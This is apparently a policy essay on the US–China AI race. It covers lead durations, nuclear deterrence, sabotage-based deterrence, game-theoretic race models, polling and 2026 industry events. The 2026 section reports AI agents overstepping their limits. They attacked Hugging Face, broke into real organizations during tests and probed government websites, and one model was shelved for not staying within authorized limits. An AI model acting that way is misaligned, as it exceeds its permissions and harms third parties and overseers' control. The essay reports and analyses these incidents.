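In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex and too subject to chance for greater intelligence to produce quick results. No country would then face a single moment when a rival pulled ahead in everything.

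Both views could be right about different fields. A program can rewrite and test code in minutes, but a new drug needs trials and a new drone needs a factory, so a sudden leap is more likely in cyber attack than in shipbuilding. A country that wanted to dominate all its rivals would probably need an advantage in both.

### How long the gap between models lasts

Epoch AI's average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models is one measure of how long a lead lasts today. Another is how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because a rival's army can download open-weight models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate predates all 2026 models, and the gap in a particular skill can be much longer than the average.

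If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a four-month lead means the leader's model can complete tasks twice as long as the follower's can. For example, when the leader's model can finish a job that takes a skilled person 16 hours, the follower's can finish one that takes 8. With a seven-month lead, the leader's model could complete tasks about 3.4 times as long (2^(7/4)).

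These ratios are a poor measure of power. Both models can break into a network that would take a skilled person 6 hours, so the lead makes no difference there. Only the leader's model can break into one that would take 12 hours, but the follower's will be able to in a little over two months. Task length also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run. With 16 times the compute, American laboratories could run far more copies even if Chinese models were just as good.

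A rival could quickly end a lead in models by stealing the best one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any laboratory can reliably keep out the best foreign spies, and note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. But a rival that stole a model would still need chips to run it on a large scale and researchers who could build the next one.

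The gaps between leading AI developers and their followers are short today partly because of distillation, in which followers train their models on the outputs of the leader's. This works only while the leader lets outsiders use its models. A company in the middle of an intelligence recursion, with AI systems developing better AI systems, might keep its best systems to itself, so a lead could last longer when it mattered most.

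A follower might also do better by using AI well than by trying to overtake the leader. Karl Mueller of RAND raises this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania. He suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if they expected to use it more effectively. Beijing would then have good reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to attack them.

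Even a long technological monopoly may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In those four years, the Soviet Union consolidated its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs for most of that time and could not be sure that using them would win a war with acceptable losses. The first country to build superintelligence might also have no safe way to force a rival to surrender.

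### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the problems that an American project to control AI worldwide would have to solve, and treats turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage as a separate problem from keeping the lead. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon.

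Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower others with cyber weapons or drones, for example, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by using AI to find every hidden submarine or to guide a missile defence that let nothing through. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against China or Russia, and the step from a lead in AI to such a monopoly is the weakest in the argument.

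James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues in the RAND collection that even enormous economic growth from AI would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy those cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it.

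An attacker could escape this danger only by destroying all the other side's weapons at once or stopping almost all of them in flight. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same moment. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it rises to 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that some missiles survive to hit the attacker's cities. Nobody could rehearse the full operation, so the attacker's leaders would have to trust figures that came largely from simulations.

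The defender could also make the attacker's task harder. It could build decoys, keep submarines in a large lake where hostile submarines can't follow, or smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance. A general could choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no AI, however intelligent, could predict the result without information about the toss. Missile defences face similar problems. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences, which would not stop a torpedo.

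Fearon accepts that all this would fail against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks that far-fetched. A more realistic objection is that a government might need years to build decoys or move its submarines, and a rival that had gained six years of progress in seven months might not give it that long. But the rival would also need time to build the sensors and missiles and train people or machines to use them, and it could not do all that in secret. Fearon's argument gives an attacker strong reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would work, though it does not prove that one is impossible.

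Fearon's argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally, and mainly when their survival is at stake. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces, and a lead in AI might bring similar gains elsewhere. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of a war. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with better AI would have an advantage on the battlefield, but the other side might still outbid it if it cared more about the outcome.

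A LawAI commentary argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, and that if deterrence does not survive, AGI is a grave danger to international security whoever wins. An advocate of racing could answer that the second case is why the United States should come first, but this assumes that the other nuclear powers would not try to stop it.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

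Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in the same collection that a slow approach to AGI could be more dangerous than a fast one. In her view, states stumble into crises when they cannot tell what a rival can do or what it would fight over. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came into conflict over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and fears that each side will spend much of that time guessing at the other's secret progress.

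Kreps thinks AGI itself could then reduce misunderstanding. Before ordering a blockade, for example, a president could use it to model how the other government would probably interpret the move and how its economy would suffer. If both governments ran simulations with similar assumptions, they might at least agree on which actions were likely to lead to war. She acknowledges that the models could make mistakes and leaders might trust them too much.

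Her argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, disclosures about models and estimates of computing power. But she admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by being open when others are not, and that China might prefer secrecy. Governments that believe they are in a race are especially unlikely to tell a rival how close they are to winning.

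If AGI would be decisive, openness could make an attack more likely, because a government that could see its rival was six months from building it would know how long it had left to act. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest if Fearon is right that there is no such decisive threshold. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser who also contributed to the collection, rejects the case for speed altogether because he expects the pace of change to make international crises likely.

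### Why a decisive lead would invite attack

Katzke and Futerman assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would be decisive, without trying to establish it. They also assume that governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival, and ask how such a government would respond to a rival's project. If the United States were about to build something that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would see a threat to its existence. It might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Beijing could try to avoid all-out nuclear war by using cyber attacks or conventional missiles, in the hope that Washington would also want to keep the conflict limited.

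They see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack, and none helps the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing to build it, and the United States would lose its main reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but satellites can photograph large data centres and analysts can estimate how much power they use. Or China might hold off attacking because it thought it could win the race, but that would require a very close race, in which the United States had no lead that would give it extra time for safety work.

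If Chinese spies can steal American models, China has less reason to attack the American AI project, but the United States loses its lead. If security is good enough to keep the spies out, China may see an attack as the only way left to stop the project.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. Their scores match those in the example of the mistrustful states A and B, including 2 for racing alone, except that mutual restraint scores 10 instead of 3. This raises the threshold from one half to 8/9, so a state could think its rival would probably race and still do better to hold back.

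This result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect even a country that races alone to risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy, since whoever controlled a decisive system could also use it at home. A president who dismissed those dangers might score racing alone at 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, even if the president trusted the rival completely.

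They also show how fear could lead a rational government to take a terrible gamble. American leaders about to build superintelligence might see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they considered Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they would go ahead on those figures. Most people would presumably not rate the two outcomes equally, but a government concerned only with its own survival might.

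The trap that Katzke and Futerman describe is unlikely to arise while Beijing does not believe a decisive moment is approaching. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not yet believe one is.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be in a worse position if it waits. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider two motives for starting one over AGI. A state might want to deny the technology's advantages to a rival or secure them for itself. Both the follower and the leader could therefore be tempted to attack, since the leader might want to stop anyone else from catching up.

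In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This precedent gives some reason to hope that a government would not attack a rival's AI programme. But the American officials did not expect a Chinese bomb to end their country's ability to defend itself. Leaders who expected that from a rival's AI would have a stronger motive to attack.

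### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to attack a rival that seems close to a strategic monopoly, and they want to use that threat to prevent a race. They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every major power knows that others will disable a project aimed at dominance, none should think it worth starting one. They believe this is already the default, because large AI projects are easy to damage.

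A state would begin with espionage, by reading a laboratory's internal messages or breaking into its scientists' phones. It could then try covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly attack the software, the cooling system or a nearby power station. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI last. An underground data centre might survive the missiles, but it could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

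Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend several measures to keep these threats from starting a war. Each government should explain in advance what it would do at each stage. Companies should build large data centres far from cities. States should also use inspections to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections without revealing a company's secrets.

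Rivals would first have to recognize a dangerous project. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected that there is no obvious threshold at which a state should attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Even fairly accurate intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 100 large projects is dangerous, and analysts flag 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag on average 9 dangerous ones and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 15 per cent of their alarms would be correct.

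The proposal also faces a tradeoff between avoiding provocation and deterring rivals. Training runs sometimes fail without interference, so a saboteur can pass off an attack as bad luck, which makes it less provocative. But a rival that mistakes the attack for a software bug will not be deterred from trying again. To deter another attempt, the saboteur has to let the rival know that the failure was sabotage, which invites retaliation.

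Sabotage also seems unlikely to work. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might be enough, since wrecking one critical training run could delay a project by months. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if laboratories became secure enough to keep out hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. Barnett and Scher point out that the margin is narrow, because laboratories would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let a rival government watch and disrupt their work.

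The most serious objection to deterrence by sabotage is the risk of escalation. During the Cold War, each side could absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back, so neither gained by going first. But a state that relies on sabotage has to attack before its rival's project succeeds. Mazarr thinks this would leave both sides watching each other with near-paranoia, in what he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A side that moved fast enough to finish first might also be able to block the attack meant to deter it.

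Mueller's essay in the RAND collection explains why threats of retaliation might not deter a preventive attack. A country that is losing the race might accept damage to its own weaker AI industry in exchange for crippling the leader's. The leader would therefore have to threaten something worse than a matching attack, and its rival might not believe it would follow through over a few damaged servers. Deterrence would be even less likely to work if the leader could not prove who had damaged them. Mueller also considers physical protection and rewards for restraint. Protection does not depend on a credible threat, but it is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed.

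Other work at RAND puts more weight on protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks, and rejects an all-out race for a first-mover advantage. Mazarr would combine similar protection with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants better defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, better intelligence on rivals' progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind.

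Hendrycks and his co-authors would probably object that protecting data centres also makes it easier to attempt a strategic monopoly, because rivals lose their means of stopping it. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual and uneven, that risk is acceptable, since no single project could gain a monopoly. But if an intelligence recursion could produce a decisive advantage within months, protecting the laboratories without limiting what they build would remove one of the few restraints on the leader.

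## Does competition make developers less careful?

People who want a longer American lead and people who oppose the race both expect developers to take fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead big enough for the United States to stop and fix a dangerous model. Rendall and colleagues want rivals to feel less need to hurry. Theorists have worked out when competition should make developers careless, but there is much less evidence on how people and companies behave.

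### The temptation to skip precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that several later studies build on. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

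A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d* (the paper writes this gap as Δ). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − *d*. By going just below it, the follower expects a payoff of almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore undercuts the leader when

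*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can work this out too. It wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Enmity | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
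| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Supporters of export controls can cite this result because doubling the lead makes the leader safer. Opponents of racing can also cite it, because only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so halving the enmity has the same effect.

A policy that changes both the lead and enmity is harder to judge. Suppose export controls increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader would then reduce its safety from 0.5 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to about 63 per cent. Nobody knows how to convert a seven-month American lead or Chinese anger about chips into these units, so we can't use the model to determine whether the controls make AI safer. It does show that anyone who defends them on safety grounds has to estimate their effect on enmity as well as on the lead.

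### More rivals, and knowing where they stand

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams knew. They assumed that each team's capability was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
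| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams make a disaster much more likely in this example. (There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field.)

The surprising result is that a race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead. A team without that knowledge can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or ruin an AI that would have come first anyway. Once it knows that a rival is just behind, it has a clear reason to cut corners. This poses a problem for anyone who, like Kreps, hopes that openness about progress will calm a race.

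*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) partly resolves this problem by adding luck, so that the team with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If its score is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *k* is 0.1, the chance is 52 per cent if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 10, and 99 per cent if it is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the leader goes back to choosing *d*/*e*.

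The more luck affects who wins, the less tempting it is to drop precautions, because few governments would accept a serious risk of disaster to raise their chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy except in highly decisive races. Openness shows some rivals that they are far apart, so they compete less, but it shows others that they are almost level, so they drop their precautions. In one of their examples, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) passes 6. Kreps could therefore be right about openness unless a small advantage in AI is enough to decide the race.

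Governments can't observe these quantities, so they act on what they believe about them. An official who announces that whoever reaches AGI first will win for good encourages people at home to think that the race is decisive and second place would be terrible. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may add risk needlessly. These models offer a plausible mechanism for the critics' complaint about race rhetoric, and it works even if no one can win for good.

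The historical evidence for the mechanism is suggestive at best. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. As the estimates converged, the United States spent enormous sums on the Manhattan Project. It carried out the first test in 1945 even though Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had worried that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable, but some of them remained uneasy until the test was over.

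Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a race that became more dangerous as it became more decisive. But the United States also entered the Second World War in December 1941, which by itself would explain much of the secrecy and haste. Their other cases, such as the rush to launch an American satellite after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, illustrate the model but don't test it, because they chose cases that fit it.

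A further result complicates the case for a wide lead. In the original model, only the winner builds a dangerous AI, so the loser's carelessness does no harm. When the loser can also cause a disaster, each side benefits less from its own care, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both take less care. This version seems closer to the AI industry, where the company in second place still trains and releases models.

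The other result concerns followers that are far behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a state deciding whether to use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. An American lead might then give American laboratories more time to work on safety while making Chinese ones more reckless.

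### Two countries that would both rather slow down

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models the race as a single choice by each of two countries, which can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control or new weapons of mass destruction. Countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.

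Accelerating alone therefore improves a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the shared cost. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a 30 per cent chance of winning. The gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. Whether countries can cooperate depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 12.

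| A country's own pace | Its rival's pace | Its payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Its payoff if the shared cost is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 72 | 62 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 48 | 38 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 60 | 50 |

With a shared cost of 10, the game is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. Each country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does, so both accelerate and get 60, although they would get 70 if both held back.

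With a shared cost of 20, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, because it will then bear the shared cost whatever it does. In this example, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below 40 per cent. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a trust dilemma. Convincing both governments that AGI is dangerous would not be enough to make them hold back if each still suspected the other would accelerate.

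Abraham and colleagues also consider a race of unknown length, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI while they wait. When the shared cost is 10, accelerating alone is worth 2 points more than holding back. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, cooperation lasts only if countries earn at least 2 points more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating. If the chance is one in ten, an extra quarter of a point is enough. Cooperation is much easier to sustain when AGI looks far away, which is another reason why it matters whether officials believe that AGI is imminent.

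In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends his models to include growing risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation. He concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### Does safety always cost speed?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions slow a team down. Their model can show how much competition would reduce care under that assumption, but it is not evidence for the assumption.

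Some precautions take time. If a company tests a finished model for two more months, it releases the model two months later. Other precautions may help a company compete. Customers will pay more for an AI agent that reliably does what they ask and leaves their other files alone, and the research that makes agents reliable is partly safety research. Carelessness can also cause delays. Abraham and colleagues suggest that hurried development could lead to minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress, and they acknowledge that countries might choose differently if speed did not add to the risk.

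Suppose, in the two-team model, that the first half of all precautions, up to a safety level of 0.5, does not slow a team down. A leader who is ahead by 0.2 can take all of those and then use its whole lead to take more, reaching a safety level of 0.7. Even at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to 30 with the same lead. Research that reduces how much precautions slow developers could therefore improve safety as much as a much longer lead would.

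The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is also doubtful. If a lead in AI isn't decisive, coming second is not so bad. In the RAND example, when the value of second place rises from 40 to 80, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 12 to 4. That is less than the shared cost of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Abraham and colleagues even allow for a second-mover advantage, where the follower benefits from the leader's efforts. Chinese developers who train their models on the answers of American models already get some of that benefit. But this will make governments more careful only if they believe second place is tolerable.

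The result also depends on their fixed shared loss. One country's acceleration creates the whole danger, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone. If one accelerating country instead reduced everyone's payoff by 10 and two reduced it by 25, a country whose rival was accelerating would do better to hold back, getting 48 rather than 45. An American official who thinks American restraint is pointless while China races is assuming that a second reckless project adds little danger to the first.

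### An experiment with an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize.

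Unsafe choices carried a delayed risk. A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Someone in the 90 per cent group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, but the results did not support them. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 per cent. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate task before the game, did not predict their choices either.

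The scoring rules may explain part of the first failure. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize instead of half. Even in the most dangerous group, that choice adds only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The expected score rises from 59 points to about 99, so the rules rewarded a little carelessness well whatever the maximum risk.

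The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after a rival had. When the players were level and a player's own last move had been Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The finding in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices, but this was barely significant when the researchers took first-round choices into account and not significant when they didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han rightly call these results exploratory and warn against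 reading them as cause and effect.

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition made anyone less careful. To find out, researchers would have to give some people the same choices and prize but a fixed target instead of an opponent. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the theoretical models hurt everyone. Older experiments on contests address the question more directly. Fernández Domingos and Han, who reviewed them, note that people often take more risk when it improves their relative performance, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes more of the prize. The size of the effect depends on the details of the contest, and the participants were not running AI companies, which have lawyers, investors and safety teams.

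### Talk of a race and support for safety rules

Critics also claim that talk of a race weakens support for regulation. The cleanest test would be to randomly split people into two groups, tell only one group that their country is in an AI race, and ask both how strongly they support safety rules.

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, comes fairly close to addressing this question. The study randomly assigned people to read one of three articles or, in a control group, no article. The first was a national-security official's call to invest heavily and stay ahead of China. The second was a warning from Elon Musk that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third added to the same warning a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

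All the groups then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even at the risk of a worse arms race, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The official's argument made little difference to either answer. The Musk warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent, but the Hawking version had no comparable effect. Testing three messages on two questions gives six comparisons, so a single clear result could be due to chance.

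The experiment can't measure the effect of the race story itself, because everyone, including the control group, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". It also included no direct question about whether companies should have to follow safety rules. Many people saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Answers to the questions on competing and cooperating were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

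More recent polls suggest the same. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of their country's leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 per cent rated it at 10. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead.

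Yet wanting to lead does not seem to make Americans hostile to safety rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April survey in which most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. The question stated the race argument about as strongly as one sentence can. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters.

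*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found similar results outside the United States. The study asked people in seven countries to choose between regulatory packages with different features. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group that includes both supposed racers.

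These polls make it unlikely that talk of a race has turned the public against safety, though support for safety might have been higher without that talk. The polls also provide little evidence about officials and executives, who hear the argument for racing more often and have more to gain from it.

### What the companies did in 2026

The clearest sign of competitive pressure came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. According to Semafor, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

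Anthropic's stated reason does not prove that competition caused the change. A company may point to its rivals to excuse something it wanted to do anyway, just as OpenAI cited China in support of looser copyright rules. Anthropic might also have found that the old pledge was too vague to keep. Breaking the pledge also does not prove that Anthropic skipped a precaution. To show that the company became less careful, someone would need to find a model that it would have held back under the old policy but released under the new one.

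Precautions failed the following summer. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Both companies were trying to measure how dangerous their models were, so these incidents don't show that they had given up on safety.

Their engineers may have built the test environments in a hurry because a rival was close behind. They may also have misjudged what the agents could do, a mistake that a company with no competitors could make just as easily. Internal schedules and emails would help tell these explanations apart. If managers had rejected a slower, better-isolated test because it would delay a launch, the case against competition would be much stronger.

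Later events fit less well with the most pessimistic models of the race. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to Axios, kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again after its agents had probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

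Companies were therefore able to stop despite the competition, but the August pauses lost them little ground. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China, and when two close rivals slow down at around the same time, neither falls far behind the other. The companies also had other reasons to act, including bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits and regulation. Because the pauses came after the accidents, they are good evidence that a company will stop once something has visibly gone wrong, but only weak evidence that it will give up a lead to prevent a danger nobody has yet seen. The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of its own tests, although the company was already under heavy scrutiny by then.

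Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, offers a different kind of evidence. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Both men know how their companies make decisions, and they would have less reason to want an agreement before slowing down if competition had no effect on how carefully they worked. But a chief executive who blames the race is also excusing himself, and a slowdown that bound everyone could protect the companies already in front. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, was trying to catch up, suggested that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary.

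Altman's promise does resemble one pattern in the experiment, where players tended to copy their rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han stress that carelessness can spread this way. If companies also match each other's precautions, one developer that makes a visible commitment that requires sacrifice could make its competitors safer.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was an attempt to get several companies to take precautions together. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a promise of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The promise is voluntary and no court can enforce it. In the two-team model, such a promise changes nothing by itself, because the trailing team still gains by secretly taking less care than agreed. The signatories are all American, so the accord does not change any pressure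 from Chinese developers.

Auditors could give a company that is behind a reason not to cut corners, if customers, investors or regulators punished companies caught doing so. Auditors could also collect the missing evidence on whether competition makes developers less careful. They could record how many days each company tests a model before release, and check whether the number falls in the weeks after a rival launches a better model.

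## Does the race framing stop rivals from coordinating on safety?

Washington and Beijing would have to reach an agreement to bring Chinese developers into a promise like the White House accord, and critics of racing think that talk of a race makes this much harder. A president who has told voters that second place means ruin can't easily accept a limit on his own country's companies, and the rival country's leader will be suspicious of any limit he proposes for that country's companies.

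The United States and China have discussed AI risks on and off since 2023, which gives a short record for testing whether the race framing stops rivals from coordinating on safety. Such coordination can mean anything rivals agree on to reduce those risks, from incident alerts and shared tests to limits on what anyone may build. The leading country gives up almost nothing by sending an alert, but it could lose its lead by accepting a limit.

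### From Woodside to the lapse of 2025

In November 2023, President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up a channel between the two governments for AI emergencies. The leaders authorized talks for the following year, but their governments took another 34 months to agree on the channel.

A large American delegation went to Geneva in May 2024 hoping to discuss AI that escapes its developers' control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed the subject as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Each government wanted to discuss the danger it took most seriously, which for Beijing was losing access to chips. The United States kept the controls and tightened them that December.

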